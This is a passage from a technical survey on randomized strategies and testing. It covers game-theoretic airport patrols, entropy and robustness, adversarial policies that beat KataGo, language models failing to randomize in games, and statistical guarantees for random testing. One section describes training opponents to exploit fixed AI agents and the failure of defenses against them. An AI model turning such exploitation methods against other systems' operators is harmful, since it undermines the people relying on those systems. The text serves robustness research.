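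Suppose two targets are worth 4 and 1 to the attacker, and one guard can cover only one of them. An attack on a guarded target gains nothing. If the guard covers the first target with probability p, attacking it gains 4(1 − p) on average, and attacking the second gains p.

| Probability of guarding the first target | Gain from attacking the first | Gain from attacking the second | Attacker's best result | Entropy |
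|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The best choice is p = 0.8, which makes both targets equally attractive. Guarding the targets evenly has the highest entropy, but it gives a worse result than always standing at the first target, which is completely predictable. Imposing a cap of ρ = 1/2 on this guard would rule out the best schedule.

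Maximum entropy is the right aim if the targets have equal values or if the defender doesn't know which target is more valuable. In the second case, the attacker may gain up to 4(1 − p) or up to 4p, depending on which target is worth 4, and p = 0.5 minimizes the larger of these.

In this example, the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, and p = 0.8 is the best choice whether or not the attacker can observe the guard. If the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, committing openly can help the defender. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which the defender gets 2 if both sides act at the same time. By publicly committing to choose between two actions with equal probability, the defender changes the attacker's best response and gets 3.5. This gain depends on the attacker learning the probabilities, and *Stackelberg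 vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) cautions that the model may not suit every situation.

### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport have too few officers to check every road and terminal at all times. In August 2007 they began using ARMOR, a program that solves a security game to decide where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport. From November it also assigned dog patrols to the eight terminals. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), ARMOR was probably the first deployed program to base security schedules on game theory.

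ARMOR needs a payoff for the police and one for the attacker for each combination of checkpoints and each road an attacker might use. The payoffs depend on the damage an attack would do and on the traffic, since officers are less likely to catch someone on a busy road. ARMOR also allows for several types of attacker, such as smugglers and terrorists, each with its own payoffs and an estimated probability.

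The solver looks for the probabilities that give the police the best expected result. For each type of attacker, yes-or-no variables select one target, and inequalities ensure that no other target would be better for that type. Older methods first merged the types into a single attacker whose plan included a target for each type, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible plans for four types and eight terminals. ARMOR's solver handles the types separately. On the largest dog-patrol problem, with 784 possible assignments, it took at most 80 seconds for four types, while an older method couldn't handle more than two types in 20 minutes.

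Officers can also impose hard constraints by requiring a checkpoint at a certain time, forbidding one, or requiring at least one within a set of time slots. ARMOR applies these rules after it has calculated the probabilities, which can destroy the randomness. In an example from Pita and colleagues, two checkpoints cover locations A and B with probability 70%, A and C with 15%, and B and C with 15%. If an officer forbids C, the schedule is always A and B. Pita and colleagues warn that frequent changes void the guarantee that the schedule is optimal, so ARMOR alerts users who forbid a likely combination or force an unlikely one. Control improvisation avoids this problem by including the hard constraint in the calculation from the start, though it does not model the payoffs of different targets.

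*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that the officers chose not to change the schedules. But the officers objected to dog patrols planned in minute detail and preferred a looser schedule that let them respond to events.

### Evidence that ARMOR helped

ARMOR's clearest improvement is over the old schedule, under which the police set up one checkpoint for the whole day at a location taken from a fixed, repeating sequence. Anyone who wrote down the locations for long enough could predict the next one. ARMOR's schedules have no such sequence and also move the checkpoints during the day.

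ARMOR's advantage over uniform randomization is harder to measure. Pita and colleagues calculated that three dog patrols scheduled by ARMOR do better than six assigned to terminals uniformly at random. On one Friday, the police's expected payoff was 1.37 with the three patrols and −1.47 with the six. But ARMOR's schedule is optimal in this model by construction, so the comparison measures the advantage only if the payoffs, which experts supplied, are right. In one check, Taylor and colleagues quadrupled the police's loss from every successful attack, and the schedules hardly changed.

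The model also assumes that attackers choose perfectly. To test this, researchers had people play a game in which they tried to steal treasure from pirates who guarded it on a random schedule. The players were not real attackers, but they earned money for doing well. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform ones in every version of the game, including those in which the players couldn't observe the guards beforehand.

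Evidence from the airport is weaker. In January 2009, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints found firearms in seven stops, including one with 16 handguns and several rifles. Taylor and colleagues call these results encouraging but not conclusive, since nobody knows how many weapons got through. *AI for Social Impact* adds that seizures of firearms and drugs rose significantly after ARMOR's introduction and that the police used it for another ten years. However, the security budget also grew, and the police began to operate several checkpoints at once, which would probably have found more weapons on any schedule. Attacks are too rare to compare, and deterrence is almost impossible to measure because it requires counting attacks that never happened.

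Several other agencies adopted similar programs. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) lists IRIS, which has scheduled US air marshals since 2009; PROTECT, which plans Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York and other ports; and TRUSTS, which researchers evaluated against fare evasion on the Los Angeles Metro.

### Attackers who see part of today's schedule

A basic security game assumes that the attacker knows the probabilities but can't see today's schedule. Suppose the guard of the two targets picks one with the right probabilities each morning and stays there all day. An attacker who looks in the morning can attack the other target in the afternoon. This gains 1 with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2, or 1.6 on average, twice the intended 0.8. If the guard chooses again at noon with the same probabilities, the attacker learns nothing about the afternoon by looking in the morning,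 and the average gain falls back to 0.8. Each target gets the same average coverage under both schedules, but the second schedule has twice the entropy, 1.44 bits instead of 0.72.

In *Security Games with Information Leakage*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) tried to compute the best defense against such partial views, but found that a key step is NP-hard even in the simplest model. In *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017) proposed a simpler approach. The defender first uses the targets' values to calculate how often to guard each one, as if the attacker couldn't see today's schedule. Then, among all the distributions over schedules that guard each target this often, the defender chooses the one with the highest entropy.

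Standard solvers save time by mixing only a few schedules, which can make patrols predictable. In one example from the 2017 paper, two rangers patrol four areas in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, and three schedules are enough to give every area the right coverage. But an attacker who checks a certain area in the morning can always find an unguarded one in the afternoon. If a ranger is there, only one schedule is possible, and it leaves two known areas open in the afternoon. Otherwise, two schedules are possible, and both leave the same area open.

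In simulated air marshal problems with 100 flights, a standard solver used 53 different schedules on average, while the maximum-entropy method produced 99,997 different schedules in 100,000 draws. In simulated patrols of nine areas over nine time steps, an attacker who could see six of the areas at the start gained little more than one who saw nothing. A defense designed for a specific leak did better when the defender knew exactly which target the attacker was watching, but worse when the defender was wrong about this or the attacker had planted a false belief.

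Sampling the maximum-entropy distribution is #P-hard in general because, as in control improvisation, it requires a weighted count of all possible schedules. For air marshals who fly out and back, Xu and colleagues showed how to compute this count in polynomial time by dynamic programming. At the time of the paper, the method was being tested for use in the air marshals' software.

### Imitating people at home

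Even if a burglar can't predict when the lights in a house will go on, he can tell that it is empty if they switch on and off in a way no human would choose. *Control Improvisation with Probabilistic Temporal Specifications* therefore bases its lighting model on real behavior, using 100 days of per-minute power readings from three lights in a British home. The model covers which lights are on, how long they stay on and what comes next, with separate probabilities for each hour of the day.

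The hourly power limits were one standard deviation above each hour's average. To meet them, the researchers first changed the model by removing periods longer than an hour from the busiest times of day, which helped in most hours but made three worse. They then also reduced the chance of switching to combinations of lights that use a lot of power. This gave the highest probability of staying within the limit in every hour. The resulting patterns looked much like the recorded ones, but the lights were on somewhat less often.

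The cap ρ contributes almost nothing to this defense. The researchers point out that sufficiently long traces can meet any cap, because the probability of each exact trace approaches zero as the traces get longer. A trace here is a list of power readings, which fluctuate even while a light stays on, so two evenings with identical lighting count as different traces even though they look the same from the street. The house is protected by the simulated evenings' resemblance to those of real occupants. The researchers tested this resemblance only by comparing power profiles and patterns in simulation, and didn't ask observers to tell the simulated evenings from real ones.

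### Maximum-entropy training and robustness

Trained agents are also open to exploitation, since an opponent can practice against a copy of an agent until it finds a weakness. Entropy regularization should mathematically offer some protection. Suppose an agent has N actions, and an opponent who knows its policy can lower the reward of each action a by an amount d(a). The average of e^{d(a)} over all the actions can be at most 1, so the opponent can lower one reward only by raising another. The agent's worst-case expected reward is then its original expected reward plus its policy's entropy in nats, minus ln N. Since ln N is fixed, the policy that maximizes expected reward plus entropy also has the best worst case.

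For example, if two actions are equally good, an agent that always picks the first can lose up to ln 2, or about 0.69, because the opponent can lower that action's reward and raise the other's. If the agent flips a fair coin instead, it loses nothing on average.

This opponent is much weaker than a real one because it can only change rewards, and it has to make some actions better to make others worse. The experimental support is also indirect, because Massiani and colleagues applied random disturbances to their pendulum and hopping robot, not ones chosen by an opponent to do the most damage.

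### Opponents trained to beat a fixed agent

Researchers usually test an agent's *exploitability* by stopping its learning and training a new opponent against it. The result is a lower bound on its exploitability, because a better opponent might find more weaknesses.

Even very strong agents do badly in this test. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The opponents won by leading KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing well, and human experts could learn to do the same. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tried three defenses: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks,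 but none withstood newly trained opponents.

None of the three defenses was randomization, and it is doubtful that randomization would be enough. Both players in Go see the whole board, so a perfect player does not need to randomize. Randomness could still make it harder to steer the program into a position that it misjudges. But most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found belonged to a single family, in which the attacker exploits groups of stones that form a loop. If a program misjudges the whole family, it may still lose, in varying ways, when it chooses at random among the moves it rates as good. Switching at random between several programs has a similar problem, because the original attack also worked unchanged on other superhuman Go programs.

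*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained additional agents to disrupt a victim in a shared environment, and an existing noise-based defense also had no effect on their attacks. That defense was designed for attackers who tamper with what an agent observes, so the result is only weak evidence about agents that randomize their own strategies.

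Training against varied opponents has had mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways to train agents for a two-player game. A new opponent learned to beat the agents from every method more than half the time, and it won 94% of its games against agents trained in a league of many opponents. By contrast, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found that Solly, an agent for Liar's Poker, became steadily harder to exploit as it played more games against itself. Trained opponents had easily beaten an early version. Liar's Poker is a bluffing game in which players hide their numbers from one another, and a good bluffer has to be unpredictable, so randomness probably matters more in this game than in Go. But the experiment varied the amount of training and didn't isolate the effect of randomizing.

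### Language models that have to randomize

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), which tested six language models on a much simpler game, a version of matching pennies. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. Row earns k for Top and Left and 2 for Bottom and Right, and Column earns 1 in both cases. Otherwise, Row earns 1 and Column earns 2.

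At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy. Column should play Left with probability 1/k, which makes Row's two choices equally good. Row should play Top half the time whatever k is, because k doesn't affect Column's earnings. Column then earns 1.5 on average. If Row always plays Top, Column can earn 2 by always playing Right.

With k = 8, all six models played Top as Row in at least 95% of their replies when they reasoned before answering. In an earlier experiment, 96% of human players did the same. In all the replies that Foster read from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the models worked out the equilibrium probabilities but then argued for a single action.

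Foster also removed the game and told the models which probabilities to use. When the probabilities were unequal, the models almost always chose the more likely action after reasoning. Showing them their earlier choices made some of them fill a quota for each action. Asked to choose between two equally likely actions ten times in a row, Gemma 4 picked each action exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences, so an opponent who had counted the first nine choices would know the tenth. A fair coin would split evenly in about 12 of 48 sequences.

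The models did much better with a tool that returned a random number. The table shows how far their choices were from the correct probabilities, in percentage points. With so few choices, even perfect randomization would show an average error of 1 to 2.5 points.

| Model | Given the probabilities, no tool | Given the probabilities, with tool | In the game, with tool | Exploitable in the game with tool? |
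|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 | no clear gain |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | no clear gain |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 5.4 | yes |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 8.5 | yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 | yes |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 | yes |

The tool let every model follow given probabilities, but it didn't make the models choose the right ones. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of its decisions when k was 2, where the two actions are equally attractive, but in only 7% when k was 4 or 8. Nemotron used it in 94% of its decisions when k was 4 or 8 but still chose poor probabilities as Column. An opponent who knew the habits of one of the four exploitable models could earn about 4% to 14% more than at equilibrium.

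Foster therefore recommends that users who know the right distribution specify it and supply the random numbers, as ARMOR does for the airport police. The gains were calculated from recorded choices, with half of the replies used to find the best response and the other half to measure it. No one has tested whether an opponent could learn these habits during play and use them against other copies of the same model.

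## What a diversity guarantee is worth in testing

Suppose a program has a million valid behaviors, and 100 of them trigger an undiscovered fault. Each test drawn by a uniform sampler has a 1/10,000 chance of triggering the fault. The chance that N independent tests all miss it is (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ, so a tester needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding it.

If every behavior has a probability of at least λ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the uniform value, the 100 faulty behaviors have a total probability of at least 1/20,000. So 60,000 tests guarantee a 95% chance of triggering the fault, however the sampler distributes the remaining probability. The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the number of faulty behaviors, so if there is only one, the same guarantee takes six million tests.

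An upper bound of ρ = 10⁻⁵ does not by itself guarantee any chance of finding the 100 behaviors that trigger the fault. It forces the sampler to use at least 100,000 behaviors, but 999,900 are harmless, so all the probability may lie on those. The bound guarantees some chance of detection only for faults that more than 900,000 behaviors trigger. To guarantee any chance of finding the 100, ρ would have to be below 1/999,900, which would make the distribution almost exactly uniform.

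| Guarantee | Chance of triggering the fault per test | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| uniform sampling | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| λ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | at least 0.005% | at most 60,000 |
| ρ = 10⁻⁵ only | between 0 and 0.1% | from 3,000 to infinitely many |

A soft constraint can also reduce or increase the number of tests needed. Suppose 100,000 of the behaviors resemble real recordings, and the improviser picks one of these 90% of the time and one of the rest 10% of the time, with equal probability within each group. The tester needs about 3,300 tests if the 100 faulty behaviors all resemble real recordings, but 270,000 if none of them do.

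### What a run without failures shows

Testers don't know the probability f that a random test fails, so they have to infer it from the results. If f is 3/N, the chance that N tests all pass is about e⁻³, or 5%, and for any larger f it is lower. After N tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that f is at most about 3/N. This bound is one in 10,000 after 30,000 passing tests and one in a million after three million. The tests must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so the bound doesn't apply to guided search.

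The bound also holds only for the distribution used in testing. Suppose a single behavior always fails and makes up 5% of real use. Under uniform sampling, there is a 97% chance that 30,000 tests will all miss it. The failure rate under uniform sampling is below 0.01%, but users see a failure one time in 20.

*Reweighting* is meant to correct for this. Each test gets a weight equal to the behavior's probability in real use divided by its probability in testing. To estimate the real failure rate, the tester adds up the weights of the failed tests and divides by the total number of tests. This estimate is right on average but can be useless in a single run. The faulty behavior above has a weight of 0.05/10⁻⁶ = 50,000. In 97% of runs of 30,000 tests, the tester never draws it and estimates a failure rate of 0. In most of the others, the tester draws it once and estimates 50,000/30,000, or 167%.

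If no weight exceeds W and N tests produce no failures, the real failure rate is at most 3W/N. With 30,000 tests, this bound is 0.1% if W is 10, but above 100%, and therefore useless, if W is 50,000. If testing can never produce some behavior that occurs in real use, there is no bound. A positive λ prevents this for valid behaviors, but W can still be very large. Reweighting also requires knowing how often each behavior occurs in real use, and a new product has no such records.

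If records do exist, a tester can draw half of the tests from them and half uniformly. Every valid behavior then has a probability of at least 5 × 10⁻⁷ in each test, so 60,000 tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100 faulty behaviors. No behavior is more than twice as likely in real use as in a test, so if all 60,000 tests pass, the real failure rate is at most 6/60,000, or 0.01%, with 95% confidence. Each guarantee takes at most twice as many tests as it would if the tester needed only that one.

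### Estimating undiscovered behavior

The 3/N bound uses only the fact that no test failed. Testers can learn more from how varied the results were. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes Böhme's observation that testing resembles discovering species in ecology. A tester can sort inputs into "species", for example by which parts of the program they run, and use statistics from ecology to estimate how much remains undiscovered.

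The *Good–Turing estimator* estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new species. It divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 30,000 tests reveal 400 species, 12 of them only once, the estimate is 12/30,000, or 0.04%. When no test has failed, *STADS* (2018) uses this estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next test will reveal an error, because a first failure would itself be a new species.

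In this example, the 3/N bound is tighter, at 0.01%. But the species approach can also predict how quickly further tests will reveal new behavior and how many species exist in total. A common formula estimates the number of unseen species as a²/(2b), where a is the number of species seen exactly once and b is the number seen exactly twice. With a = 12 and b = 6, the formula gives an estimate of about 12 unseen species.

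The Good–Turing estimate depends heavily on how the tester defines a species. If each of the million behaviors is its own species, nearly all of the 30,000 uniform tests produce a species seen only once, and the estimate is 97%. This is accurate but useless as a bound on failures. If the tester distinguishes only "pass" and "fail", a run without failures has no species seen exactly once, so the estimate is 0 even if 100 faulty behaviors remain. The figure is therefore only an estimate and, unlike 3/N, has no stated confidence.

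### The dispute over spreading tests out

Random tests sometimes land close together. *Adaptive random testing*, introduced in 2001, is designed to spread them out. In its original form, it usually draws ten random candidates, measures the distance from each to the nearest earlier test, and runs the candidate with the largest distance. If the earlier tests were 0.2 and 0.9, a candidate at 0.55 would be chosen over one at 0.25.

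Adaptive random testing relies on the observation that failing inputs tend to cluster (Huang, Sun and colleagues, *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, 2020). For instance, a program that miscalculates the price of large orders may fail for every order above 100 items. If an input passes, its neighbors probably pass too, so a distant input is a better choice for the next test. Chen, Kuo and colleagues also found in *Code Coverage of Adaptive Random Testing* that spread-out tests run more of a program's code than the same number of ordinary random tests.

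The possible gain is limited, however. Suppose the million behaviors form a line on which the 100 faulty ones are neighbors. A tester who knows this can try every hundredth behavior in random order, which finds the fault after 5,000 tests on average and 10,000 at most. Uniform sampling takes 10,000 on average, so knowing the size and shape of the faulty region halves the average. The gain is larger for a 95% chance of finding the fault, which takes 9,500 tests instead of 30,000. *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008) calculated how much such knowledge can help and found that some existing methods were already close to that limit without using it.

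In this example, a method that more than doubles the time per test is slower on average than random testing. In *Adaptive random testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) argued that adaptive random testing is usually slower for the same reason. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with artificial faults. On a simple program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while the adaptive method took prohibitively long. Even when the number of tests was small and fixed and computing time was ignored, the adaptive method was only slightly more likely to find a failure. They also objected that earlier studies relied on simulations or on programs that failed unrealistically often.

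The extra time comes from calculating distances. With ten candidates per test, 30,000 tests require about 4.5 billion distances, which take 75 minutes at a microsecond each. If a test takes a millisecond, 30,000 random tests take only 30 seconds, so the adaptive method is far too slow. If each test is a one-minute driving simulation, 30,000 tests take three weeks, and another 75 minutes hardly matters.

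Meyer (2011) replied for his group in *Testing insights* after Arcuri and Briand criticized its version of the method. He agreed that the number of faults found over time matters more than the number of tests. But he rejected evidence from artificial faults, which in his experience resemble typing errors more than mistakes in a programmer's logic. His objection is reasonable, but his group had tested real software, and the adaptive method still took 1.6 times as long as random testing to find the first fault, although it usually needed fewer tests.

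Other researchers reduced the computing time. Barus, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *A Cost-Effective Random Testing Method for Programs with Non-Numeric Inputs*, describe each input by categories, such as payment type and customer type, and measure the distance between two inputs by counting the categories in which they differ. The program keeps only a running count of each value, so choosing a test takes no longer after a million tests than after ten. This method was significantly better than random testing on 10 of 14 programs and about equal on three others, but the experiments used artificial faults, so Meyer's objection applies to them too. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing*, instead search for an approximate nearest neighbor. On more than 30 programs, this found faults about as well as the original method with less computation.

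The 2020 survey concludes that adaptive random testing works best when failures are rare, inputs have few dimensions and the failing inputs form a few compact regions. Otherwise, it can be worse than random testing. The survey recommends the method only when choosing a test takes much less time than running one. It also finds that only 4 of 78 simulation studies and 26 of 73 experiments with real programs checked whether their results were statistically significant.

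Language models are a promising application because each query is slow and costly. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) tested 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with gaps for the user's input. They scored each ordering of the tests from 0 to 100 by how early the failures appeared, with random order scoring about 50. The best distance measure, which treats two texts as similar if they compress well together, raised the average score by about 7 points, but the results varied widely. The score rose from 48 to 83 on a navigation task and fell from 50 to 36 on a logic task with three objects.

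A larger comparison found almost no advantage from diversity alone. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways to choose 50 to 200 inputs for testing a neural network when people have to label each input. The table shows results for four of these methods, averaged over 22 classification problems.

| How the inputs were chosen | Wrong predictions found | Groups of similar failures | Error in estimated accuracy (points) |
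|---|---|---|---|
| at random | 15.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| most varied features | 15.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| network least certain | 59.1 | 6.9 | 35.9 |
| least like the training data | 105.1 | 10.2 | 73.1 |

Choosing varied inputs found about as many failures as choosing at random. Choosing inputs where the network was likely to fail helped far more, but the resulting sample was useless for estimating accuracy. A tester who wants to find failures and estimate accuracy should keep a separate random sample for the estimate. Testers can also combine variety with uncertainty, though *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026) still describes computing time as a major limitation of most diversity-based methods.

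### Checking the sampler

The detection arithmetic depends on the sampler having its claimed distribution. Even when the algorithm is proven correct, a programming error can skew the output. The standard statistical test for such errors counts how often each behavior appears. It needs an average of at least five samples per behavior, or at least five million samples for a million behaviors.

*Barbarik* needs far fewer samples, and the number doesn't depend on how many solutions there are. It draws one solution from the sampler under test and another from a trusted uniform sampler, then constructs a new formula that allows only these two. A uniform sampler should produce both equally often. If the sampler under test favors some solutions, its own draw is probably one of them, and comparing how often it produces each one reveals the bias.

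*On Testing of Samplers* (2020) explains that Barbarik accepts nearly uniform samplers with high probability. It also rejects, with high probability, samplers that are far from uniform, but only if they treat the two solutions the same way in the new formula as in the original. A sampler that behaves differently on the new formula could wrongly pass. The paper also introduces Barbarik2, which can check samplers whose intended distribution isn't uniform.

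There is also a wide gap between the samplers a test must accept as "near" and those it must reject as "far". In the experiments of *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (2023), Barbarik3 had to accept a sampler if every probability was within 5% of its target, but had to reject one only if its total variation distance from the target exceeded 0.9. Each decision had to be right with probability at least 0.8. A sampler that never produces half of the valid behaviors has a distance of 0.5, so the test isn't guaranteed to reject it. One that leaves out only the 100 faulty behaviors has a distance of 0.0001. Even a check designed to look for those 100 would need about 30,000 samples to detect their absence, as many as it takes to find the fault itself. A quick statistical check therefore can't confirm a positive λ, which has to come from a proof and correct code.

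Barbarik's other weakness is that it needs a trusted sampler. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues, 2025) uses five tests that don't. They compare properties of the samples, such as how often each variable is true, with the values expected under uniform sampling. One test counts repeated solutions. On average, 3,000 uniform samples from a million behaviors contain 4.5 matching pairs. A sampler that uses only 100,000 of the behaviors, as a cap of ρ = 10⁻⁵ allows, would produce about 45.

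Of the seven samplers tested, only UniGen3 passed all five tests. KUS passed two, SPUR, STS and Smarch passed one each, and QuickSampler and CMSGen failed all five. SPUR passed only one even though it has a proof of uniformity and Barbarik used it as the trusted sampler. CMSGen's developers had adjusted its settings until Barbarik's results were satisfactory, so its failure shows the danger of tuning a sampler to a single test. UniGen3's success is limited because the main set of formulas included only those from which it could draw 1,000 samples within ten minutes.

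### Errors in the rules and the model

Even a perfect sampler generates only behaviors that its rules allow. Suppose a network protocol allows a reset after any packet, but the tester's automaton allows one only after a data packet. If the 100 faulty behaviors all contain a reset at another point, they aren't in I, and no number of tests will find them. The bounds λ and ρ still hold, but for a set that wrongly excludes these behaviors.

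A correct protocol rule can also exclude inputs worth testing, since an attacker doesn't have to follow the protocol. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* suggests either relaxing the rules to allow certain deviations or generating valid traces and then altering them. The guarantees for the valid traces don't necessarily hold for the altered ones.

A missing rule has the opposite effect. If I contains nine million invalid behaviors along with the million valid ones, uniform sampling needs about 300,000 tests instead of 30,000. For a patrolling drone, a missing rule is dangerous. If nobody wrote down that the drone must avoid the hangar, it can fly in while satisfying every constraint.

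Errors can also arise when someone translates a correct rule into logic. Omitting "always", for example, makes the toy rule against adjacent 1s apply only to the first symbol. The rule then accepts the invalid trace 011 along with the five correct ones, and a uniform improviser produces 011 one time in six. Counting the valid traces by hand for a short length reveals the mistake, because the hand count is five and the algorithm's count is six.

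When a system is subject to random events, the probabilities in its model can also be wrong. Suppose a drone passes ten windy points and, according to the model, has a 1% chance of being blown off course at each. It would then complete 90% of its flights, which satisfies a soft constraint with ε = 0.1. If the true chance is 3%, it completes only 74%. Simulators have similar errors, as the pedestrian experiment on the test track showed.

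A test also has to detect a failure when one occurs. If the check detects only half of the failures, finding the fault takes 60,000 uniform tests instead of 30,000. If the rule that defines a failure is wrong, a test that triggers the fault may count as a pass.

Inspecting generated traces helps testers find rules that allow too much, because invalid traces eventually appear among the samples. It is much less useful for finding rules that forbid too much, because the valid traces they exclude never appear. To find those rules, a tester can collect valid behaviors from another source, such as recorded network traffic, and check that the automaton accepts them.
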